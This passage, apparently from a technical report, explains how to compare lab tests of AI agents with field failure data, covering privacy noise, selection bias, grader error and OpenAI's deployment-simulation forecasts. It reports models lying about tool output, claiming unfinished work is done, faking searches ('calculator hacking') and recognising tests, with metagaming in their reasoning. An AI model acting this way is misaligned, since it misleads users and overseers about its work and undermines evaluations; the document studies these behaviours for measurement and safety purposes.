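The number *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values protect people better. *δ* is a small allowance for exceptions and can be zero for simple counts. If *δ* is zero and *ε* is 0.1, adding the customer's conversation can make any result at most 1.1 times as likely. The limit rises to 2.7 times when *ε* is 1 and about 22,000 times when it is 10. The guarantee does not depend on how well a language model removes personal details, and it holds even if an attacker planted other conversations in the data.

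To publish a count this way, an analyst usually adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks sharply at zero. If each user contributes one conversation, no user can change the count by more than 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of √2/*ε*. The table compares this noise with the variation between random samples of 250,000 conversations.

| How often the failure occurs | Expected cases | Standard deviation from sampling | Noise at epsilon 1 | Noise at epsilon 0.1 |
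|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 conversations | 25 | 5 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Once in 1,000 | 250 | 16 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Once in 100 | 2,500 | 50 | 1.4 | 14 |

At an epsilon of 1, the noise adds little to the sampling uncertainty. At 0.1, a true count of 25 would give a published figure between about −5 and 55 in 95% of cases. A failure that never happened would give a figure between −30 and 30, so the analyst could hardly tell the two apart. The same noise would barely affect a count of 2,500.

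When users contribute more than one conversation, protecting each user's whole history requires more noise. With up to ten conversations per user, the standard deviation of the noise at an epsilon of 1 rises from 1.4 to 14. Protecting a business in this way takes even more noise. If the refund shop had 1,000 conversations in the sample, hiding its presence would require a standard deviation of about 1,400. The analyst could instead use only a few of the shop's conversations, but would then lose most of its failures.

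Every extra question also uses up part of the guarantee, because the epsilons of separate results add up. An analyst who wants to count 20 kinds of failure with a total epsilon of 1 could give each count an epsilon of 0.05. The noise on each count would then have a standard deviation of 28, more than the 25 cases the analyst is trying to count.

### Urania and what it leaves out

Descriptions of clusters are harder to protect with noise than counts are. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from Google Research that protects both. It summarises conversations and converts the summaries to embeddings much as Clio does, but it finds the cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster that falls below a threshold.

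For the other clusters, a language model reads a sample of the conversations and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the keywords with the highest resulting counts. Another model writes the description from those keywords alone, so it cannot repeat a private detail, but it also has no direct information about anything the keywords don't cover. If the list contains "refund" and "payment" but nothing about wrong amounts, the description is unlikely to mention the missing $18.

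Noise can also push an empty cluster over the size threshold. Urania then gives the cluster random keywords so that nobody can tell it was empty. A researcher looking for unusual failures could mistake its description for a real finding.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio were also found by Urania. It found 72% of them with almost no privacy protection, but only 8% at the strongest setting they tried. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even at the strongest setting, the epsilons added up to at least 4, which is a much weaker guarantee than the values of 0.1 and 1 in the table above.

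The first small step towards stronger privacy cut the number of summaries by 11%, but it cut the share of topics found by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out some kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Rare kinds are likely candidates, since a small group has little influence on where the cluster centres go. Language models that compared the two sets of summaries chose Urania's in 62 to 70% of cases. But the model that scored each summary separately gave both sets an average below 1.4 out of 5, so the preference for Urania's means little.

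Urania resisted the planted-conversation attack better than Clio. Annamalai and colleagues found that the attack's answers were right in 15 to 51% of cases at an epsilon of 25 and in 58 to 100% at an epsilon of 50, compared with 100% for Clio. They chose these epsilon values mainly to compare Urania with Clio's auditor, and both are too large to guarantee much privacy in theory. They also acknowledge that Urania loses a lot of useful detail and that it protects single conversations rather than everything a user has written.

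A comparison with laboratory tests also needs two facts about the same run, such as whether a tool timed out and whether the agent then failed. *SHIP* (2026), which describes a newer differentially private method, notes that earlier work mostly publishes noisy counts for one attribute at a time. From such counts, an analyst could estimate how many runs had a timeout and how many failed, but not how many of the runs with a timeout failed.

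Google has since published a study that does combine attributes. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters and estimated how common each of 21 features was in each cluster. One feature records whether the user threw away an image and started again with nearly the same prompt, which is a plausible sign of failure. A provider could use a similar design to publish the failure rate among agent runs that had a timeout.

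This approach works best for large groups. The study's total epsilon was at most 0.04. If all of it were used on a single count, the simple Laplace method would add noise with a standard deviation of 35. That is small compared with the average cluster of about 2,600 conversations, but larger than the whole count for a failure with 25 cases. Google also excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations as an extra protection.

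## How selection distorts the comparison between test and field

Privacy thresholds hide small groups, journalists pass over dull failures, and customers don't report errors they never noticed. These filters lower the visibility of some types of failure more than others, so they distort the proportions of each type in field data as well as the counts. If every type had a visibility of 1%, the counts would be 100 times too small, but the proportions would be right apart from chance, and an analyst could still compare them with those from a laboratory test.

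### How a correct test can look wrong

For each failure type *k*, the expected number of records is again exposures times failure probability times visibility:

$$N_k = E_k \times p_k \times V_k$$

Suppose that in 100,000 runs, agents delete data 10 times and silently enter a wrong value 1,000 times. People soon notice missing data, so half of the deletions are recorded, which gives 5 records. Only one in 1,000 wrong entries is recorded, which gives 1 record. A laboratory test that found wrong entries 100 times as common as deletions would be correct. But anyone who checked it against the records would find deletions five times as common as wrong entries, and might conclude that the test was wrong about which failure is more common.

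The order reverses because wrong entries are 100 times as frequent as deletions, but deletions are 500 times as visible. A visibility gap that large is plausible, because some failures are practically invisible. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist reports it, and the operator eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

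Records of harm also depend on how closely people supervise the agent. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that the failure causes harm. In its invented example, a lender's AI system fails on 3% of 1,000 loan applications a month. If 85% of those failures go through unchecked, the lender has an average of 25.5 harmful incidents a month. If human reviewers catch 85% of them, the average is 4.5. A laboratory test would measure a 3% failure rate in both cases.

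### Why failure records do not give failure rates

A collection that contains only failures can show how many of them involved a timeout. A perturbation test measures how many runs with a timeout fail. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{timeout}) = \frac{P(\text{timeout} \mid \text{failure}) \times P(\text{failure})}{P(\text{timeout})}$$

Say the shop has records of 100 failed refunds, and 40 of them involved a timeout. That gives P(timeout | failure) as 40%, but failure records contain neither of the other two quantities on the right. Even if the shop knows that the 100 failures came from 10,000 refunds, the answer still depends on how common timeouts are:

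| Share of all runs with a timeout | Failure rate with a timeout | Failure rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 1% | 1% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 3% |

The same 100 records are therefore consistent with timeouts being very dangerous, making no difference, or being associated with fewer failures. A tester who found a 20% failure rate under timeouts could be right, or could be off by a factor of 40.

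The 40% may be too high, because failures with a timeout are easier to spot. If they were twice as likely as other failures to be recorded, the true share would be 25%.

The shop can fill the gap by counting timeouts in all its runs, or in a random sample of the successful ones. It can't do this for wrong prices, which leave no error to count.

Even with both rates in hand, the comparison with a test is not quite fair. Testers cause timeouts at random, whereas in the shop they probably cluster in busy hours and long runs, which may fail more often for other reasons. Srivastava and Sah recommend a check called the E-value. If runs with a timeout fail *R* times as often as others, a hidden factor could explain the whole difference only if it raised both the chance of a timeout and the chance of failure by a factor of at least

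$$R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

For a doubled failure rate, that is about 3.4. Run length could plausibly have an effect that large on both, so the shop should compare runs of similar length.

### Weak agents and hard tasks that never reach the field

Companies normally deploy only the agents that did well in testing, so they never find out how the others would have performed in the field. Psychologists know this problem from entrance exams and call it range restriction. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people it let in.

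Suppose test scores correlate at 0.6 with field performance across all candidate agents. If scores follow a bell curve, deploying only the top-scoring quarter or so halves the spread of scores, which lowers the correlation among deployed agents to about 0.35. Test scores would then seem to explain 12% of the variance in field performance instead of 36%.

The usual correction is a formula by Thorndike, which Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, set out and test:

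$$\rho = \frac{r\,(S/s)}{\sqrt{1 + r^2\,(S^2/s^2 - 1)}}$$

Here *r* is the correlation among deployed agents, *s* is the standard deviation of their scores, *S* is the standard deviation of all candidates' scores, and *ρ* is the corrected correlation. Setting *r* to 0.35 and *S*/*s* to 2 gives back 0.6.

The formula assumes that field performance rises in a straight line with test score and varies around that line by the same amount at every score. It also assumes that companies chose agents by that score, which is doubtful because most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed use no formal benchmarks. Thorndike had a second formula for selection on some other variable, such as an expert's rating, but it requires a record of that variable for every candidate, so neither formula will help if a manager rejected an agent on a hunch.

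Yes-or-no outcomes are harder still, because nobody knows what share of the rejected candidates would have succeeded. Pfaffel and colleagues use a model fitted to the selected candidates to fill in the missing outcomes with plausible values many times, then average the results. In their simulations, this method was more accurate than Thorndike's formulas and also gave a valid estimate of the overall success rate. The method still requires that selection depended only on recorded variables.

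None of these corrections makes up for a small sample. With ten deployed agents, an observed correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.36 to 0.80.

Users also select tasks. In its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared its usage data from November 2025 with METR's benchmark, which measures how long a task would take a skilled human and how often a model completes it. On METR's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time at a task length of two hours. The success rate was 50% at about 3.5 hours in Anthropic's API data, which came mostly from the same model, and at about 19 hours among users of the Claude.ai app.

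Anthropic offers two explanations for the gap: users break long tasks into steps and correct Claude along the way, and they bring tasks they expect to work. Claude also judged its own success in the usage data, so part of the gap could be due to lenient grading. The data can't separate these causes, but they do show that a field success rate is weak evidence about a benchmark score when users choose the tasks.

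Task selection can even make the better agent look worse. Suppose a shop uses two agents to handle refunds. Agent A succeeds on 95% of simple refunds and 60% of disputed ones, while agent B succeeds on 90% and 30%. Any laboratory test that gives both agents the same mix will rank A first. But if the shop's staff trust A with disputes, so that they make up half of A's work and only 5% of B's, A will succeed in 77.5% of its runs and B in 87%. If the shop recorded which refunds were disputed, it can correct for this by comparing the agents on each type separately.

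### Grader error on rare failures

When failures are rare, false alarms waste a clerk's time and inflate the measured failure rate. For example, a grader might catch 90% of failures (its sensitivity, or recall) and pass 99% of good runs (its specificity). In 100,000 runs with a true failure rate of 0.1%, it would flag 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good runs. The measured failure rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the flagged runs would be failures.

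The same grader would be fairly accurate in the laboratory. If a perturbation test made 40% of runs fail, the grader would measure a failure rate of 36.6%. An analyst who used it for both would therefore slightly understate the failure rate in the test and greatly overstate it in the field.

When the true rate is low, even a small false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the measured rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that at a true rate of 0.1%, a specificity of 99.9% makes the measured rate 90% too high.

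If analysts know the grader's error rates, they can correct the measured rate with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{m + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Here *m* is the measured rate and *π̂* is the corrected rate. In the example, (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 gives 0.001, the true rate.

The corrected failure rate is imprecise because the numerator is the difference between two small, nearly equal numbers. Suppose a clerk checked 1,000 good runs to estimate the specificity and found that the grader had wrongly flagged 10. The true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.7%.

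The clerk would have to check about 150,000 good runs to estimate the failure rate to within about 0.05 percentage points this way. Reading 150,000 random runs instead would turn up about 150 failures and give a better estimate without any grader. It makes more sense to read the 1,089 flagged runs, which removes all the false alarms and leaves only the 10 missed failures to estimate.

Weak graders make the correction less stable. The variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/*J*², where *J* is the denominator of the fraction above (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). A grader's error rates may also change with the material. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models in a comparison, the result could place the better model below the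 worse one with high confidence.

Measuring a grader's errors on test traces may give the wrong correction for field traces. Laboratory faults are often more clear-cut than real ones, so the grader may well catch a smaller share of failures in the field. A team comparing test and field results would need hand-checked examples from both.

The Rogan-Gladen correction fails when a grader flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore in *Catching One in Five*. In 100 generated conversations, the agent's automatic quality gate flagged no failures, while human review confirmed 23 defects. When the measured failure rate is zero, the corrected estimate is zero or negative, whatever the grader's sensitivity.

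The model behind the gate had flagged many of the problems, and in a larger set of 220 conversations it flagged a suspected bug in 125 of them. But the gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so these flags didn't affect the results. A reported failure rate of zero may therefore depend more on the software around a grader than on how well the agent worked.

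Classification errors can change the ranking of failure types when error rates differ by category. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a large collection of incidents sorted by a classifier. The share of incidents that belonged in their assigned category ranged from 93% in the best category to 13% in the worst. At those rates, a category with 300 incidents could contain 39 correctly sorted ones, while a category with 100 could contain 93.

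### Bounds when most runs are unchecked

Suppose the shop has 1,000 runs, a clerk has checked 200 of them, and 10 of those failed. If the clerk picked the 200 at random, the estimated failure rate is 5%, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 9%. If the clerk picked them in some other way, we can conclude from the data alone only that the rate is between 1% (10 of 1,000, if every unchecked run succeeded) and 81% (810 of 1,000, if every unchecked run failed).

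Statisticians call these Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. The gap between them equals the unchecked share, here 80 percentage points, and checking more runs in the same biased way narrows the gap only slowly. To get a useful answer, the shop has to add an assumption it can defend.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, mostly people with symptoms or known contacts got tests, so Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, assumed that untested people were infected no more often than tested people. If the clerk mainly checks runs that drew a complaint or looked odd, the shop can likewise assume that unchecked runs fail no more often than checked ones. This assumption lowers the upper bound from 81% to 5%.

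Errors in the checks widen the range again. If up to a tenth of the 190 runs that the clerk passed were failures, the upper bound would be 14.5%. In Illinois, where about 0.5% of people had been tested, Manski and Molinari allowed for up to 40% of negative results being wrong, and could conclude only that between 0.1% and 51.7% of the population had been infected.

The assumption is false if, for example, the clerk checks only refunds above $200 and the agent makes most of its mistakes on smaller ones. Unchecked runs would then fail more often than checked runs, and the true rate could exceed 5%.

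A shop may be able to set limits on how biased its checks are. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) uses limits on how selective testing was to bound the infection rate. If a shop's checked runs fail at least as often as its unchecked runs, but no more than five times as often, its overall failure rate is between 1.8% and 5%.

Bounds are useful for comparing field data with a laboratory test because they show which predictions the field data can rule out. A predicted failure rate of 3% fits all the ranges above. A prediction of 20% fits the range of 1 to 81%, so anyone rejecting it has to defend the assumption about unchecked runs.

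### Weighting by known visibility

If an analyst knows the visibility *V* of each recorded failure, they can count each record as 1/*V* failures. In the example of deletions and wrong entries, this gives 5 / 0.5 = 10 deletions and 1 / 0.001 = 1,000 wrong entries, which restores the correct order. But a failure type that produces one record on average has a 37% chance of producing none, and the weighted estimate is then zero even if 1,000 failures occurred.

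Weighting works much better when the shop itself sets the chance that each run gets read. Suppose a grader marks 500 of 10,000 refund runs as suspicious. The clerk reads a random half of those and a random 2% of the other 9,500, and finds 30 failures among the suspicious runs and 2 among the rest. Each of the 30 counts twice and each of the 2 counts 50 times, which gives an estimated 160 failures, or 1.6% of all runs. Without weights, the clerk's 32 failures in 440 runs would give a failure rate of 7.3%.

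The two failures with a weight of 50 account for 100 of the estimated 160. If the clerk had found only one such failure, the estimate would have been 110, and with three it would have been 210. The shop could make the estimate steadier by reading more of the runs that don't look suspicious.

The same weights can correct for a difference between the tasks in a test and those in use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) weights each test run by how much more or less common its task will be after release than in the test. The developer has to know that ratio, and the test must include every task that users will bring. When a language model does the labelling, every true failure must also have some chance of being checked against the truth. A wrong price that agrees with every record the clerk can see has no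 such chance, so weighting cannot correct for it.

The share of failures that lead to complaints is unknown, but complaints can still support comparisons within one system. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of reports with its share of everyone who used the system. If lamps make up 20% of refunds but 35% of complaints, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. If lamp buyers also file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per wrong refund as the average customer, then wrong refunds are at least 1.4 times as common among lamp refunds as among all refunds (1.75 / 1.25).

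Dai and colleagues tested the method on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, where it picked out groups already known to fare worse. But the limit of 1.25 has to come from a source other than the complaints, such as a small random audit of the shop's lamp refunds and other refunds.

### Estimating hidden failures from two lists

Capture-recapture began as a way to count animals, and it uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate what both have missed. Suppose users reported 60 failures, an audit found 50, and 10 appear on both lists. Users had reported 10 of the audit's 50 failures, or 20%. If they reported 20% of all failures, the total is 60 / 0.2, or 300:

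$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{10} = 300$$

The two lists together contain 100 different failures, so about 200 more are on neither list. Because only 10 failures appear on both lists, the estimate has a standard error of roughly 70 from chance alone.

The bigger problem, as with the two incident databases, is that obvious failures tend to appear on both lists and silent ones on neither. Suppose there are 200 obvious failures, of which users report 25% and the audit finds 20%, and 1,000 silent failures, of which users report 1% and the audit finds 1%. The lists would again hold about 60 and 50 failures, with about 10 in common, and the formula would again give an estimate of 300, when the true number is 1,200.

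The estimate can also be too high. If the auditor skips runs that already drew a complaint, the overlap shrinks and the estimate grows. The same happens if the shop doesn't recognise that a complaint and an audit record describe the same refund.

A third list helps a little. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) explains that standard models for three or more lists allow any two of them to be related. These models still assume no interaction among all the lists at once. That assumption fails if a wrong refund is hard for customers, clerks and graders to notice.

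Random auditing is a better remedy. If the audit is equally likely to catch every failure, the method works even when users report some kinds far more often than others. But the auditor must recognise silent failures as reliably as obvious ones, and human auditors miss some failures too. In the coffee study, two annotators separately read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The formula gives a total of about 17 defective conversations, barely more than the 16 that at least one annotator marked, but both could have missed the same subtle defects.

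### When nobody has found a failure

A check that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If 300 randomly chosen runs contain none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. This is the rule of three: with no failures in *n* runs, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. It follows from asking which failure rate *p* would give a 5% chance of seeing no failures at all:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

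Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to the quality gate, which caught none of 23 defects. Its true sensitivity could still be as high as 13%.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the checker would recognise every failure. If the checker catches only half of them, the limit doubles. In general, the limit is 3/(*E* × *V*), where *E* is the number of runs and *V* is the visibility, the probability that a failure is recorded. If a million runs produced no record of a failure whose visibility is 0.001, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures. When the visibility is unknown, an absence of records sets no limit on the failure rate.

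The shop must also choose the number of runs in advance. A developer who keeps checking until the limit looks good enough will stop too early more often than a 95% confidence level allows. The rule also covers only one defined type of failure, and a developer may be more worried about types that nobody has thought of.

Li and colleagues address both problems. Their method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next run will show a new type of failure, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it on 5,001 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, in which a language model's descriptions of the failures formed 538 categories. Sampling repeatedly from these sessions, they needed an average of 3,045 draws to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. For a single type defined in advance, 30 runs without that failure are enough to reach the same limit by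 the rule of three.

Their experiment treated every session that an earlier grader had scored well as free of failures. Silent failures in those sessions could not count as new types, so 3,045 may be too few. Estimates of the total number of types have a similar bias. Chao's estimator, a common one, uses the number of types seen exactly once and exactly twice, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that it gives only a lower bound.

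### Matching the repair to the source

Each repair needs information that only some holders of the data have:

| Source | Repair that suits it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's logs | Random or weighted audit, with the rule of three if it finds nothing | Every run has a known chance of a check, and the clerk can recognise a failure |
| Deployer's logs plus complaints | Capture-recapture | One list catches silent and obvious failures equally well |
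| Runs somebody checked for unknown reasons | Manski bounds | Nothing for the widest bounds; an assumption about unchecked runs for useful ones |
| Complaints alone | Comparison of groups | The mix of customers is known, and reporting differs between groups by a limited factor |
| Provider's logs with a grader | Hand checks of flagged runs and of a sample of the rest, or Rogan-Gladen | Somebody may read the text, and the error rates come from similar traces |
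| Field results for deployed agents only | Range-restriction correction | Scores exist for the rejected candidates too |
| Fixed categories with small counts suppressed | Bounds from the threshold | The threshold is known, and each account contributed one conversation |

A suppressed count can still put an upper limit on how often a failure occurs. If a provider withholds any answer given in fewer than 50 of 250,000 conversations, a missing answer means a rate below 0.02%. That might be enough to reject a laboratory prediction of 1%. The limit doesn't hold for failures confined to one account or for open-ended clusters, because the privacy filters can hide even common failures in those cases.

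The table omits public incident records, including the Agent Incident Registry. Their exposures and visibility are both unknown, so none of these methods can turn them into failure rates. Srivastava and Sah propose Manski bounds for such databases, but the bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows, and for silent failures that share is probably close to 100%.

Field data could still show trends in failures if the share reported stayed constant, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, gives reasons to doubt that it does. Public attention to AI increases reporting, but incidents are reported less once they become routine. The study suggests that the second effect is probably much larger.

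Analysts also cannot use the number of news reports on an incident to measure its visibility. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific volunteer often submits many of the reports on an incident in the AI Incident Database. One such volunteer stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time.

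## Forecasting field failure rates by replaying real conversations

An AI company with its own logs can forecast how often a new model will fail, then measure the failures with the same instruments after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reported such a comparison for OpenAI's ChatGPT. The method, Deployment Simulation, takes real conversations with an older model and has the new model write the next reply. This is probably the most direct published check of pre-release forecasts against field rates, though it isn't a perturbation test, because nobody introduces faults on purpose.

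### How the replay works

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in software that imitates ChatGPT's.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
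4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions of a grader for each kind, and record the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

To do this, the refund agent's provider would take a stored conversation up to the point where the customer writes that her lamp arrived broken, and let the new model continue from there. Williams and colleagues have the model write only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

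The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: about 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business, API and coding traffic. Graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or extremism. The other nine include some that are closer to an agent's failures, such as inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work that isn't done.

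The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The April forecasts were blind because nobody on the team looked at the field results until 21 April, but they were made after OpenAI had decided to release the model.

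### Good on large changes, no better overall

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from excellent to badly wrong. These are six of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
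| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools means misstating or inventing a tool's output. Before anyone looked at the field data, the simulation showed that the rate of this behavior had tripled. Calculator hacking means that an agent uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, and the simulation predicted a fall when the rate more than tripled.

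Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test of harmful content, a set of hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across nine kinds of content and three releases, the field rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. In the other 14 cases, where the rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times.

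Hard prompts are also a poor guide to how common a behaviour is. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of the hard prompts about sexual content and 16.9% of those about violence. These rates were about 60 times and 1,200 times its respective rates in use, so no single conversion factor can turn such scores into field rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and field rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of behaviour and release. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.4's field rates run from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000, so even a forecast based only on common behaviours staying common will correlate well. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the simulation has a correlation of 0.88. Repeating GPT-5.2's rates gives 0.87 and is also typically off by a factor of about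 1.5.

The registered test used a stricter score. If the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies and the forecast rate was *p*, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

A lower score is better, because it means the observed count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation beat the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score gives most weight to common behaviours and large errors. The simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled out its good forecast for lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

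The result also changed as the team revised its work. The table gives the p-value at each stage, which is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good:

| Stage | Simulation against old rates | Simulation against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but blind | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

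The corrections fixed two errors that had favoured the simulation. A mistake had weakened the registered estimates from the hard prompts, and GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts had been copied as 74 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues found these errors after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the 0.047 as confirmation. The hard prompts were also an unreliable baseline, because the team converted each score into a rate by fitting a line to just three earlier models.

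Only the March forecasts could have informed the release decision, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. The simulation seems to add a warning when a behaviour is about to change a lot. Its forecasts were closer to the actual rates than the old rates were in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change that much.

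### The environment caused the worst errors

A forecast can miss because the sampled conversations differ from those the new model will have, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations after release:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{field rate}} = \frac{r(\text{5.4 on 5.2's openings})}{r(\text{5.4 on 5.4's openings})} \times \frac{r(\text{5.4 on 5.4's openings})}{r(\text{5.4 in use})}$$

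Here *r* is the rate that the grader measures. The first fraction changes only the conversations, so it isolates the effect of the sample. The second keeps the model and the source of the conversations the same, so any remaining difference comes from the environment. The two errors can cancel. If the old conversations doubled a rate and the environment halved it, the forecast would look perfect.

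The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the environment's errors came mainly from generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and it has since fixed the mismatch. This is encouraging because software is easier to fix than a wrong prediction of how users will behave. But the GPT-5 models were released close together, and people probably used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not work as well for a model with very different abilities.

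The age of the conversations may also affect the forecasts' accuracy. Failure rates often varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. The team drew conversations from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones might have produced more accurate forecasts.

A simulated refund desk has the same two weaknesses. Its customers may ask for different things than real customers do, and its payment service may behave differently from the real one. Without real runs of the same agent, its builders can't tell which weakness is distorting the results.

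### Tests that look like tests

A model can also behave differently in a laboratory test than in real use because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whole conversations that GPT-5.2 had produced and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copy labelled 98.9 to 100% of ordinary test runs as tests, depending on the test, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggests it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

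A model that can spot a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, so the team also had a monitor search the model's reasoning for metagaming, meaning thoughts about how somebody is overseeing or scoring it. The monitor found metagaming in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, 29% of runs on SWE-Bench, a common coding test, and 62 to 76% of runs on tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks. It also rated how strongly these thoughts affected the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 51 and 73 for the last two groups of tests and below 0.1 for real conversations. Because these are a language model's readings of another model's reasoning, the exact values mean little, but the gap is very large. OpenAI also writes on its alignment blog that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

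None of the tests in this comparison injected tool faults, so how much the problem affects perturbation tests is unknown. An agent that suspects a test might look up the lamp's price twice and catch an error it would miss in real use. It might also assume an odd price is part of the test and continue. A replayed conversation lacks most of the obvious signs of a test because a real user wrote the request.

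### Replaying coding agents

Chats are easier to replay than agent sessions. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, and nobody can restore every outside system to its state during the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the damage the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model, GPT-5.4, to simulate the tools.

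They worked with about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI's own employees. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, and the unreleased GPT-5.5 continued them. The model that simulated the tools could consult four things:

- the original run, so that it could give the same answer to the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually execute commands
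- a database of past tool calls and responses
- network services that it could read but not change

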